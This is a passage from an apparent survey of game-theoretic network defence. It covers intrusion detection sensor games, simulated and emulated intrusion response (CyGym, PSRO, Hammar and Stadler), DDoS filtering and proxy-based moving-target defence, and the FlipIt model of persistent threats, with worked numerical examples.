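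*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) uses a simpler objective, which allows stronger guarantees. In its zero-sum game, the defender places sensors and randomises the directions they face. Ten sensors with four directions each have over a million joint settings, but the defender's best reply splits into ten small problems, one per sensor. The algorithm provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The tests used a 361-cell grid with up to eight sensors and 50 listed intruder paths.

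The split works because the payoff is the logarithm of the probability of missing the intruder, which adds up across sensors. But two plans with the same average logarithm can miss different shares of intruders. For example, if a network has two routes and the defender has two sensors that each catch half the intruders, placing one on each route lets 50% through. If the defender instead puts both on a route chosen by coin toss, the average logarithm is the same, but 62.5% get through. Bhargav and colleagues avoid the calculation that makes the mixed game hard for Lin and colleagues, but the equilibrium they compute need not minimise the share of intruders who get through.

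### Attackers who learn on the way

In all three versions of Lin and colleagues' game, the attacker picks complete routes at the start and never changes them. Real intruders who fail at one way in try another. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models this behaviour. The defender spends a limited budget on making each security measure slower to break, and the attacker sees each attempt succeed or fail before choosing the next. A successful attack that takes time $T$ is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$ to the attacker, where $\lambda$ measures the attacker's impatience.

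In one example from Tan and colleagues, the attacker can take a slow but certain route or break through a first barrier that opens 20 quick follow-up attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who judges each path separately takes the slow route, worth 0.082, while one who plans to move from one follow-up to the next gets 0.177. A defender who prepared only for attackers committed to a single path would badly underestimate the second route. Tan and colleagues show that the adaptive attacker's best plan is quick to compute on networks built by joining parts end to end or side by side, because each available step has a priority number and the attacker always takes the step with the highest.

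The defender may learn during the game as well. *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2021) models a defender who tracks the attacker's position and moves resources in response at every step, which assumes the intruder has already been found. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025), an earlier paper by Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, models a defender who does not know how accurate the sensors are and estimates this from repeated play. The paper proves a limit on the defender's losses while learning.

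## Intrusion: responding inside a simulated network

A defender who suspects an intrusion can scan machines for more evidence, cut them off from the network or reset them to a clean state, but each of these interrupts people's work. After resetting a server, the defender may not know whether the intruder had already moved to another machine, and the intruder may try to get back in. This makes response a stochastic game in which neither player sees the whole state.

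The payoffs of such a game have no formula. Ten machines, each either clean or compromised, have 1,024 possible combinations before counting their software, connections and unfinished work, and a strategy has to specify a response to every series of alerts. Researchers therefore estimate the payoffs by simulating the network many times with a given pair of strategies and averaging the results.

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator for this purpose. Its game is general-sum and covers detection and mitigation. Lanier and Vorobeychik apply it to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has been breaking into US critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021.

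### The game in CyGym

The state of machine $i$ is $x_i = (d_i, c_i)$, where $d_i$ describes its type, operating system and software, and $c_i$ indicates whether the attacker controls it. Machines run jobs, which represent the organisation's productive work. A job succeeds if its own machine, or another one within reach, has suitable software and spare capacity. In each step, each player chooses a type of action and the machines to apply it to.

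| Player | Action | Effect | Payoff per machine, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Clean | Removes the attacker, but keeps the machine busy | +0.30 if compromised, −0.01 if not |
| Defender | Scan | Checks recent traffic for anything unusual | −0.50 |
| Defender | Checkpoint | Saves the current state | −0.50 |
| Defender | Restore | Returns to the last checkpoint, losing later work | −1.00 |
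| Defender | Upgrade | Installs newer software, but keeps the machine busy | −1.00 |
| Defender | Block or unblock | Closes or opens a connection | −0.50 |
| Attacker | Attack | Takes over machines with a matching flaw | +1, or +10 through a domain controller |
| Attacker | Probe | Finds neighbouring machines | +0.10 per discovery |

Doing nothing carries no penalty. The defender gains 1 for each completed job. In every step, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1 for each compromised machine. Domain controllers, the servers that manage logins, are especially valuable because an attacker who holds one succeeds in every later attack.

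The defender sees each machine's configuration and an anomaly score from a detector trained on normal traffic, but not whether the machine is compromised. The attacker knows which machines it controls but has to probe to find others, and cannot see the anomaly scores. Ideally, each player would keep a probability for every possible state, but that takes too much computation, so the strategies in CyGym rely on recent observations.

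The Volt Typhoon game starts with 10 machines, can grow to 20 and lasts 30 steps. The attacker starts with 40% of the machines and has five more that the defender can never clean. Other machines join and leave at random. A second version gives the attacker a zero-day, a way of exploiting a flaw that the defender does not know about. This makes the game Bayesian because the attacker knows which zero-day it has, but the defender knows only the probability of each one until the attacker uses the zero-day. The defender must also know both players' payoffs, the known exploits and the pattern of ordinary work.

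### Double oracle and PSRO

CyGym has far too many strategies to list, so Lanier and Vorobeychik start with a small game and enlarge it. This is the double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, illustrated with a robot planning its path while an adversary places sensors. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a player's best reply. The method has four steps:

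1. Give each player one or more strategies and work out the payoffs for every pair.
2. Solve this small game for a Nash equilibrium.
3. Find each player's best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching all possible strategies and not only those on the list.
4. Add the new replies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither player has a reply that does better than the equilibrium.

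Suppose an attacker targets one of 100 machines and the defender checks one. Machine A is worth 6, machine B is worth 3 and the other 98 are worth 1 each. The attacker gains the machine's value, and the defender loses it, unless the defender checks that machine. Both players start with only A on their lists of actions. The attacker's best reply is B, so B joins the attacker's list. The attacker now always chooses B, so the defender's best reply is to check B, which joins the defender's list. With both machines on both lists, the equilibrium is for the defender to check A two-thirds of the time and for the attacker to target A one-third of the time, and the attacker gains 2 on average. Targeting any other machine would gain the attacker only 1, and checking one would raise the defender's average loss to 4, so the method stops. It solves a game with 10,000 pairs of actions by examining four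 of them and searching for a few best replies.

RGR, the detector-placement method described earlier, works in the same way. In a stochastic game, however, each item on the lists must be a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions from observations. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One player trains while the other's strategy stays fixed, so the training is an ordinary single-learner problem. Simulations then provide the payoffs for each new pair of policies.

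PSRO also allows different rules for choosing the opponent to train against. Using the small game's Nash equilibrium gives double oracle, while always using the opponent's latest policy gives iterated best response. In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues list fictitious play as another special case and note that PSRO in principle covers general-sum games with many players. PSRO keeps older policies because, as *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) explains, there may be no clear ranking of policies from worse to better, and a defence trained only against the newest attack may therefore fail against the first one.

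CyGym's version is called DOAR (Double Oracle with Actor Response Ascent). Its main difficulty is the number of possible actions, since an action can involve any group of machines and 20 machines form more than a million groups. DOAR trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value of an action. For each machine separately, it scores every possible move, keeps the five best and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. It then merges the choices into a single action. The result only has to improve on the current strategy, so DOAR can stop before finding the best reply. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that it may miss moves that are valuable only in combination.

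Simulating every pair of policies takes most of the computing time, since 20 policies on each side make 400 pairs and each pair needs many runs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a way to reduce the number of simulations. A related method, MetaDOAR, can search for replies in larger networks.

### CyGym's results

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared the computed defence with no defence, random actions, and a fixed routine of a scan every seven days and a full reset every 30 days. The table shows average payoffs against the computed attacker. CyGym scales different parts of the payoffs by different factors, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

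| Defence | Defender, known exploits | Attacker, known exploits | Defender, with zero-day | Attacker, with zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | −14.7 | 1,328 | −32.4 | 612 |
| Random | Below −14.7 | 1,429 | −73.2 | 645 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 | −108.4 | 954 |
| Fixed routine | −442.2 | 840 | −1,500.1 | 780 |

The computed defence gave the defender the best payoff in both versions. With known exploits, however, the attacker earned 4% more against it than against no defence. The defender may have gained partly from the 0.30 reward for cleaning a compromised machine, since both sides earn something when the attacker keeps retaking a machine and the defender keeps cleaning it. In the zero-day version, the computed defence cut the attacker's payoff by 36% compared with no defence.

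The fixed routine gave the defender by far the worst result, but with known exploits it also held the attacker to the lowest payoff. Most of the defender's loss had little to do with attacks. In the zero-day version, the defender lost 1,486 even when the attacker did nothing. If each step is one day, the basic charges for four scans and one reset of 20 machines come to only 60, so the size of the loss probably depends on the scaling. This result does not show that monthly resets are a bad idea.

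The attacker also has a large head start because it already controls many machines. With known exploits, an attacker that did nothing still earned 971 against the computed defence, almost three-quarters of what the computed attacker earned.

The comparisons show only that a few simple alternatives do no better than the computed pair, though Lanier and Vorobeychik take them as confirmation that the pair is close to an equilibrium. A stronger test would train new attackers against the finished defence and measure its exploitability. The computed attacker's payoff against random defence has a standard deviation of 0.001 on an average of 1,429, which is puzzling because both the defence and the network are supposed to change at random.

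### When the defender gives up

Lanier and Vorobeychik then set the value of a completed job at 0.1, 1 and 10. The computed defender scanned less often when jobs were more valuable, because defensive actions delay them. Raising the cost of defence had the same effect, and at the highest costs the defender stopped defending. The defender also scanned less in larger networks, even though more machines were compromised there. Each scan covers a smaller share of the machines in a larger network.

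A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose cleaning a machine takes it out of use for $b$ steps, each of which would have produced work worth $v$. If the machine would otherwise stay compromised for $k$ steps, at a cost of $r$ per step, cleaning is worthwhile when

$$rk > vb.$$

With $r = 1$ and $b = 2$, cleaning must keep the attacker out for more than two steps to be worthwhile when $v = 1$, and for more than 20 when $v = 10$. In a 30-step game against an attacker who keeps coming back, the defender will rarely get 20 clean steps.

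This is sound advice if the payoffs are right. A company should not stop a production line to remove a nuisance program that does almost no harm. But in CyGym, damage builds up slowly and evenly, and compromised machines mostly keep working. That is a poor description of an intruder who waits inside a power company's network and then causes a blackout. If each step also carried a 1% chance of a loss of 2,000, the expected loss from leaving the machine compromised would rise from 1 to 21 per step, and cleaning it would be worthwhile even if that kept the attacker out for only one step. The game also leaves out any damage after step 30.

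DOAR's search may add to the effect. Cleaning one machine achieves little if its neighbours can immediately reinfect it, while cleaning several and blocking their connections might work. A search that scores machines separately could miss that plan and wrongly rate defence as not worthwhile. The finding is therefore better read as a warning about how much the advice depends on the payoffs than as a reason for defenders facing Volt Typhoon to stop scanning.

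### Hammar and Stadler's emulated networks

A simulator such as CyGym represents a machine by a few numbers. An emulated network runs real operating systems, services and attack tools on virtual machines or in containers, which are isolated software environments sharing one computer. Emulation is much slower than simulation but can reveal mistakes in the simulator. In Hammar's 2026 comparison of 19 training platforms for cyber defence, CyGym is one of ten that offer only simulation.

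In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) emulated a network of 31 devices and recorded the intrusion alerts in 23,000 intervals of 30 seconds, or about eight days. They used these measurements to build a simulator, learned strategies in it and tested them on the emulated network. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* follows the same three steps.

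Their zero-sum game is much simpler than CyGym's. The state is only whether an intrusion has not started, is under way or has ended. The attacker chooses when to start and when to leave. The defender chooses when to use the next of seven responses, which follow a fixed order from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts, while the defender sees only the alerts and uses them to update $b$, the probability that an intrusion is under way, assuming the attacker follows the equilibrium strategy.

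Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender should be more likely to respond as $b$ rises and less likely when many responses remain. The learning method therefore only has to find a set of thresholds, which it does by a form of fictitious play. Training took about five hours and the tests on the emulated network another 12. Intrusions lasted an average of two intervals against the learned defence and three against a defence based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system. The learned defence blocked more of the attacker's traffic, but also slightly more customers. Responding to any alert cut the average length of an intrusion to almost zero, but only because it usually shut the network to everyone before an intrusion began.

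The attacker in this test adapts only its timing. Once inside, it runs commands drawn at random from a fixed list, so the results provide little evidence of how the defence would perform against an intruder who changes methods or chooses targets in response to it.

The newest version of this work, *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), adds two games that give the defender more choices. In one, played on a 64-host network, the defender can move machines between zones, change access rights or shut machines down. In the other, the defender decides how many copies of a service to run. In the 64-host game, a weight $\eta$ sets how much uninterrupted service counts relative to the harm from intrusion, so a high enough $\eta$ would discourage defence, just as valuable work does in CyGym. A single attack or response can take minutes on the emulated network but milliseconds in simulation.

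In all the games, the learned strategies did slightly worse on the emulated network than in simulation. Where Hammar compared them with fixed rules, they did clearly better. Hammar attributes the gap between simulation and emulation to factors such as network delays and background processes. The small gap is encouraging, but the simulator was fitted to data from the same emulated network, where the customers and attackers are programs. For safety reasons, Hammar has not tried the strategies on a live network.

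Hammar also proves a limit on the harm a wrong simulator can do. If the probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha$ in total, the payoff of a given pair of strategies changes by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest payoff in one step and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. The guarantee is weak. With $\beta = 1$ and Hammar's setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of $\alpha = 0.01$ allows a change of 99, when the total payoff can never exceed 100. In practice the strategies were more robust. Hammar trained defences with wrong values for the chance of an intrusion, which was really 1% per step. The simulator's predictions were noticeably off, but the defences performed almost as well as before on the emulated network. That test used an attacker with a fixed strategy.

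Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, show how hard it is to measure a more detailed network. Their emulated plant has two water tanks and three supervisory computers, and the defender can reset any of them. Estimating the traffic for every combination of state and response would take about 100 million measurements, or roughly a century at 30 seconds per measurement. They collected 40,000 over 14 days and assumed that traffic depends only on the attacker's latest action, so their simulator ignores how a reset changes the traffic. This may explain part of the gap they found between simulation and emulation.

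Le and Stadler's method keeps 500 guesses about the state of the plant, updates them as traffic arrives and passes a summary to a neural network that picks the response. Training took about an hour. On the emulated plant, the defence did almost as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. The penalties favoured continued defence, because a tampered tank adds 10 per step and resetting it adds 3. Le and Stadler trained and tested the defence against three attackers with fixed rules, one of which avoids recently reset machines. The setup is therefore not a game, and nothing guarantees the defence's performance against an attacker who studies it.

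Other researchers use emulation to check individual responses before carrying them out. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), language models work out what the attacker has probably done and write recovery commands, which the system tests on a virtual copy of the network. This method does not compute an equilibrium either.

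## Denial of service: filtering traffic and moving servers

A DDoS attack is usually over within minutes, so the defender needs a strategy that is ready before it starts, whereas a defender facing an intruder can often wait for more alerts before acting. Researchers have built games around two ways of mitigating an attack: filtering the incoming traffic and moving the service out of the attacker's reach. Signalling games deal with detection, which here means distinguishing customers from bots, the hijacked machines that send the attack traffic.

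### Choosing a filter

A filter might block any address that sends more than a certain number of requests per second. A low limit catches more bots but also shuts out more customers. In 2010, Qishi Wu and colleagues modelled this trade-off as a game in which the attacker chooses how many machines send traffic and how fast, and the defender sets a filter that may also block real users. Spyridopoulos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2013), in *A game theoretic defence framework against DoS/DDoS cyber attacks*, gave the attacker more options than earlier work had, varying the cost of an attack, the number of machines and the statistical pattern of their traffic. The game is zero-sum, and each side chooses only once.

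A small traffic model shows what the two sides are fighting over. Customers send an amount of traffic $\ell$ over a link with capacity $C$, and the attacker has $m$ machines that each send at rate $r$. The filter wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the customers' traffic and lets through a share $u$ of the attacker's. If the remaining traffic still exceeds the capacity, the link drops the excess from everyone in proportion. The share of legitimate traffic lost is then

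$$L = 1 - (1-f)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C}{(1-f)\,\ell + u\,m\,r}\right\}.$$

Suppose the capacity is 100 units and 80 customers send one unit each. The attacker can use 12 fast bots that send 10 units each or 45 slow bots that send one unit each. A lenient filter blocks nobody. With the fast bots, total traffic is 200 units, so customers lose half of theirs. With the slow bots, the total is 125 units and customers lose a fifth. A strict filter tightens its rules until it has blocked every bot, but it also blocks some customer traffic. Customers lose 10% of their traffic when the bots are fast and easy to recognise, and 30% when the bots are slow and resemble customers.

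| Legitimate traffic lost | Fast bots | Slow bots |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 10% | 30% |
| Lenient filter | 50% | 20% |

The best fixed choice is the strict filter, with a worst-case loss of 30%. If the defender instead uses the strict filter with probability $p$, the average loss is $10p + 50(1-p) = 50 - 40p$ against fast bots and $30p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 10p$ against slow ones. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$, where the loss is 26% whichever bots the attacker uses. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use fast bots one time in five.

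Because the game is zero-sum, the 26% is a ceiling. Medium-speed bots that cause a 15% loss for customers under the strict filter and a 35% loss under the lenient one would cause an average loss of only 23%. Spyridopoulos and colleagues prove the same kind of result for their larger game, which has a single optimal defence. That defence caps the attacker's payoff, and only a rational attacker reaches the cap.

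However, capping the attacker's payoff does not always cap the damage. If the payoff subtracts the attack's cost, a zero-sum game counts that cost as a gain for the defender. With a payoff cap of 26, an attacker willing to spend the equivalent of 15 could still take away 41% of the legitimate traffic.

### When the attacker can test the filter

The 26% also depends on the attacker not knowing which filter is running. An attacker can find out by sending fast traffic and checking whether it gets through. Against an attacker who always knows the current setting, the customers lose 30% when the filter is strict and 50% when it is lenient, or 38% on average, which is worse than leaving the strict filter on permanently. If the defender redraws the setting at regular intervals, randomising beats the fixed strict filter only if the attacker needs more than two-thirds of each interval to identify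 the new setting.

The defender can avoid this simply by applying the strict filter to a random 60% of senders and the lenient one to the rest at the same time, which leaves no current setting to discover. In the traffic model, customers then lose about 24% against fast bots and 18% against slow ones, less than the 26% from switching the whole filter back and forth. Switching wastes capacity because the link is partly idle while the filter is strict and overloaded while it is lenient. However, an attacker with many spare machines could work out which of them face the lenient filter and use only those.

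In the thesis *Defense Against Network Attacks Using Game Theory*, Khirwadkar (2011) objects to a different assumption, that each side knows the other's payoffs. The thesis models DDoS as a repeated game and solves it with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the record of the other's past actions. In the filter example, the defender should filter strictly whenever fast bots have made up more than 20% of past attacks.

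This method is easy to run but easy to predict. An attacker who kept the same record could use slow bots when the strict filter was due and fast bots when the lenient one was. Fast attacks would settle at one round in five, all against the lenient filter, and customers would lose 34%. The usual remedy is to make the defender's reply partly random.

### Tests of filtering games

Spyridopoulos and colleagues tested their model in ns2, a network simulator, and the results matched the theory. Since they gave the simulator the same parameters as the mathematical model, the match confirms the calculations more than the assumptions about traffic. In *A game inspired defense mechanism against distributed denial of service attacks*, Bedi, Shiva and Roy (2014) first simulated a game in which the defender looks for the best firewall settings. They then built the defence from open-source tools and ran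 it on DeterLab, a public testbed for security experiments. They report promising results in both settings. A testbed can show whether the software reacts in time, which the formula above assumes.

A defender can save time during an attack by solving the game in advance and storing the answers. *An Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for DDoS Attacks* (Govindaraj et al., 2021) describes a system that does this with a Bayesian game. One component computes the Nash equilibrium, a database stores the resulting strategies and a search engine looks up the right one. In simulation, the system had a detection rate of over 80%, a prevention rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 6%. If the 90% refers to attacks the system had already detected, it stopped about 72% of all attacks. If the 6% is a share of harmless requests, a site with a million legitimate requests a day would have 60,000 false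 alarms a day.

A lookup table works only for attacks that someone anticipated. In *Game Theory for Strategic DDoS Mitigation*, Thakoor, Vayanos and colleagues consider internet providers that run their defences as software and can therefore shift capacity between them as an attack develops. They point out that an intelligent attacker can exploit such a system by changing the mix of attack traffic, which a static defence can't handle well, and they propose a game model to plan for these changes.

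### Hiding the service behind proxies

Filtering leaves the service at a known address. The alternative is to hide it behind proxies, intermediate servers that pass requests on. Venkatesan, Albanese and colleagues, in *A Moving Target Defense Approach to Mitigate DDoS Attacks against Proxy-Based Architectures*, describe how earlier designs such as MOTAG work:

1. A client contacts a lookup server, whose address is public, and passes a test such as logging in or solving a computational puzzle.
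2. The lookup server sends the client to a randomly chosen proxy, whose address is secret. The proxy relays requests to the real server, which accepts traffic only from proxies.
3. If attackers flood a proxy, the lookup server starts new ones, shuffles the affected clients and divides them among the new proxies.

If a proxy with a secret address is flooded, one of its clients is an insider, either a malicious user or an attacker using stolen credentials. Shuffling clients among new proxies can separate most of them from the insiders. If 1,000 clients include 10 insiders and the defender spreads them over 20 new proxies, about 60% of the clients land on a proxy with no insider. With 100 insiders, fewer than 1% do. The approach therefore depends on insiders being rare, as Venkatesan and colleagues assume. They also assume that the attacker can flood several proxies at once but not the networks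 of internet providers or cloud companies. The lookup server's address is public, so it has to withstand floods by itself.

The defender can move clients to a new proxy without interrupting their sessions, because the real server keeps the record of each session and the proxies only relay traffic. A bank customer, for example, does not have to start again.

The main weakness of these designs is that they react only after a flood begins. Venkatesan and colleagues show that an insider can exploit this by logging in again and again, learning a random proxy's address each time, and leaving before the attack. They call this proxy harvesting. Finding all $N$ proxies takes an average of about

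$$N\ln N + 0.577N + 0.5$$

requests, or 225 for 50 proxies. Most of that effort goes on the last few. By the same reasoning, an insider finds half the proxies after about 34 requests and 90% after about 111, and several insiders can share the work. Shuffling the clients afterwards achieves nothing if the insider has already gone.

Venkatesan and colleagues propose two remedies. One, BIND-SPLIT, assigns each client to one proxy and keeps that assignment across logins, so each insider can reveal only one address. The defender can search for the insider among that proxy's clients. If 200 clients share a proxy and the defender halves the suspect group after each flood, eight rounds isolate a single insider. At two minutes a round, the search takes 16 minutes. Most attacks end sooner, but fixed assignments let the defender resume the search during the next attack. However, they can also leave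 some proxies overloaded and others nearly idle.

The other remedy, PROTAG, replaces proxies periodically even when nobody is attacking. A simple calculation shows how much replacement this needs. Suppose insiders make $\lambda$ requests an hour and the defender replaces $\rho$ randomly chosen proxies an hour. The attacker's knowledge stops growing when new discoveries balance lost ones, and the share of current proxies the attacker knows is then

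$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}.$$

If the defender replaces one proxy per request, the attacker still knows half of the proxies. To keep that share to 10%, the defender must replace nine proxies per request, regardless of the total number. If each proxy serves 200 clients, the defender must move 1,800 clients every time an insider logs in. Slowing repeated logins is therefore at least as important as moving clients quickly.

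Using theory and simulation, Venkatesan and colleagues found that their approach limits the number of proxies an attacker can discover and isolates malicious clients. Fleck, Kesidis and colleagues tested a similar defence on a prototype in Amazon's cloud and used a mathematical model to extrapolate to larger systems (*Moving-target Defense against Botnet Reconnaissance and an Adversarial Coupon-Collection Model*, 2017). Both papers study how well a given defence works, but not whether a defender who weighs its costs would choose it against an attacker who adapts.

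### Solving the moving game by simulation

Wright, Venkatesan and colleagues (2016) addressed that question in *Moving Target Defense Against DDoS Attacks*. Their game has no payoff formula, because the outcome depends on thousands of small events, such as which proxy an insider reaches. They therefore simulated clients and attackers as separate actors and estimated the payoffs from the results, an approach called empirical game-theoretic analysis. They took their strategies from earlier DDoS papers instead of training new ones. Lanier and Vorobeychik later also estimated payoffs by simulation in CyGym.

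The analysis covered 41 versions of the game with different conditions. Each version gave each player 10 to 20 strategies, so there were 100 to 400 pairs of strategies to simulate per version.

A defence can still work well when its estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose simulations of the filter example put the loss from the strict filter against slow bots at 34% when it is actually 30%. The defender would then use the strict filter 56% of the time instead of 60%, and the worst-case loss would rise from 26% to about 28%.

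Wright and colleagues found evidence that several strategies from the literature are stable, meaning that players have no reason to switch to another of the strategies considered. For the defender, these include moving servers before an attack and blocking suspected insiders; for the attacker, they include delaying the attack. The best choice varied considerably with the conditions, and the paper gives guidelines on when each strategy is likely to work.

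The number of proxy addresses an insider can collect before attacking helps to explain these results. An insider who attacks at once with one address out of 50 disrupts 2% of the clients, while one who waits for 111 requests can disrupt 90%. Waiting becomes less useful once the defender starts replacing proxies, because old addresses expire. But every replacement uses the defender's resources, even when no attack is coming, so a service that attackers rarely target may do better to wait for an attack before replacing its proxies.

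Blocking suspected insiders can also shut out innocent clients. If 10,000 clients are spread evenly over 50 proxies and one is an insider, the first flood leaves 200 suspects. If the defender reshuffles everyone and a second flood follows, about four innocent clients will have been on both flooded proxies by chance. Blocking all the suspects then would shut out those four along with the insider. Reshuffling again and waiting for a third flood would clear nearly all of the innocent clients. How long to wait depends on whether losing a client is worse than another outage.

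These equilibria hold only among the strategies on the list, because the method does not search for new attacks as PSRO does.

### Computing a moving defence more quickly

A defender with many servers to protect may also find the game too slow to solve. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a repeated game in which the defender covers one of $K$ targets in each round and the attacker strikes one. Both can base their choices on the previous round. The best strategy for the defender to commit to is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but calculating it exactly involves $K^3$ yes-or-no variables. With five targets, there are 125 variables and about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible combinations, although good algorithms do not have to check them all.

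Their alternative comes from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A zero-determinant strategy sets the defender's probabilities after each possible outcome so that the players' long-run average payoffs satisfy

$$\alpha\,\bar{u}_D + \beta\,\bar{u}_A + \gamma = 0,$$

whatever the attacker does. The defender picks $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which fixes a straight line on which the two payoffs must lie, and looks for the line that gives the defender the best result. Such strategies exist only under certain conditions on the payoffs. When they do, Cheng and colleagues prove that the best of them can at most equal the Stackelberg result, and that the time to compute it grows only in proportion to $K^3$.

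The first test of the zero-determinant strategy used a simulated network of connected devices, where the defender moves a protection service from one device to another. The Stackelberg strategy did slightly better in most settings, and the two were equal in some. In 50 randomly generated games of each size, the zero-determinant method was much faster, and the gap widened with the number of targets. The second test used a crowdsourcing platform, where a worker alternated between honest and malicious behaviour. When the worker started out malicious, the zero-determinant strategy earned more than the Stackelberg strategy, which assumes an opponent who always gives the best response.

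Neither test involved a flood of traffic, and the game would need changes to describe one. It lets the attacker strike only one target per round, whereas a botnet can flood many proxies at once. It also averages the penalty for moving over all possible starting points, so a defender who leaves the service in place incurs the same penalty as one who moves it. The model therefore can't help decide how often to move proxies, which is the main question about moving them.

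### Telling customers from bots

Filters and proxies both work better if the defender can tell customers from bots. This problem can be modelled as a signalling game, a Bayesian game in which one player knows its own type and acts first, and the other sees the action but not the type. The sender of a request is either a customer or a bot, the signal is how the sender behaves, and the server decides whether to serve the request.

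Suppose the server asks every sender to solve a puzzle that takes 2 units of computing time. Access is worth 3 units to a customer and 1 to a bot. Customers solve the puzzle and bots don't, so this signal tells the server exactly which senders are customers. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. It requires a test that takes more effort than access is worth to a bot, but less than it is worth to a customer.

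An attacker who uses other people's machines may pay almost nothing for computing time. If solving the puzzle lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.5, bots solve it as well. This produces a pooling equilibrium, in which solving the puzzle doesn't help the server distinguish bots from customers, so the server must rely on its initial estimate of the share of requests that come from bots. If the server gains 1 from serving a customer and loses 4 from serving a bot, it should accept every request when fewer than one in five comes from a bot, and reject every request otherwise. Puzzles have failed in other ways too. Venkatesan and colleagues show that insiders facing DoSE, a proxy design that uses puzzles, can divide the puzzles among themselves, solve them in parallel and learn several proxy addresses at once.

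Forcing bots to imitate customers still helps. In the filter example, a bot that sends at a customer's speed puts a tenth as much traffic on the link as a fast bot, so the attacker needs ten times as many machines to do the same damage.

*Playing Defense by Offense*, by Lukyanenko, Mazalov and colleagues, proposes a defence in which real users resubmit their requests according to a strategy derived from a game, and the server drops requests from an attacker who sends a constant stream. The defence avoids identifying anyone because the attacker forges other users' addresses, so blocking by address would shut out those users. This suits attacks that exhaust a server's processing capacity. It would work poorly against a flooded network link, since the extra requests would add to the congestion.

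In a stealthy link-flooding attack, the attacker overloads a few links that lead to the target area, and can use ordinary-looking traffic that never reaches the target's own filter because it is addressed to other machines. Aydeger, Manshaei and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Defense against Stealthy Link Flooding Attacks*, note that such attacks can bypass traditional DDoS defences, and combine a signalling game with moving target defence to counter them.

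### One attacker and one defender

Nearly all these games treat the attacking side as a single player, which is reasonable for a botnet under one controller, however many machines it contains. But attacks are cheap enough that a well-known service could easily face several attackers at once. Venkatesan and colleagues cite a price of $150 for a week-long attack.

In the filter example, suppose one attacker sends the 12 fast bots and another sends the 45 slow ones at the same moment. Under the lenient filter, 245 units of traffic compete for 100 units of capacity, and customers lose 59%. Under the strict filter they lose 30%, assuming it still blocks every bot. The defender who is strict 60% of the time loses about 42% on average, above the supposed ceiling of 26%, and would have lost less by always using the strict filter. The ceiling fails because the original table did not include combined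 attacks. A single attacker with two botnets could do the same thing, so the game needs to include combined attacks, up to the largest the defender expects.

The defending side often consists of several players as well. Khirwadkar explains that filtering works best close to the source of the attack, before the traffic congests the links in between, but that victims often have no access to the routers there. The internet providers that do have access would have to pay for filters that mainly protect other companies' customers. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore treat providers as separate players that compete for customers, and simulate the costs and benefits of joint filtering across the whole internet. In the two-player games, by contrast, the defender owns every filter and proxy its strategy uses.

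## Persistent threats: retaking control of a system

A defender facing an APT has to reset computers and passwords on a schedule, much as PROTAG replaces proxies, without waiting for signs of an attack. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) developed the best-known model of this problem, *FlipIt*, largely at the security company RSA, which had suffered a targeted attack in 2011. FlipIt covers only mitigation, meaning how often the defender should throw intruders out, and does not address how to find them.

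### The rules

An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a computer or a whole network. Either can move at any time, which gives that player control at once but reduces their payoff. Neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who had control only by moving, and a player who already had control has wasted the move.

If the resource is a password, the defender moves by resetting it, and the attacker moves by cracking it or buying it on an underground forum. If the resource is a computer, the defender reinstalls the software, and the attacker exploits a flaw or persuades someone to open an infected attachment. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) also apply the game to replacing encryption keys, rebuilding virtual machines and auditing cloud providers.

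Each player's payoff in this general-sum game is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

### How often to reset

Suppose both players move at fixed intervals, each choosing the time of the first move at random. The defender moves $a$ times a week at a cost of $k$ per move, and the attacker $b$ times a week at $K$ per move. Costs are measured in weeks of control, so $k = 1$ means that a reset costs the defender as much as losing the system for a week.

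If $a \ge b$, the attacker moves at most once between two resets. The probability of an attack in any such interval is $b/a$. The attack is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker keeps control for half of it. The attacker therefore has control for $b/(2a)$ of the time, and the payoffs are

$$U_D = 1 - \frac{b}{2a} - ka, \qquad U_A = \frac{b}{2a} - Kb = b\left(\frac{1}{2a} - K\right).$$

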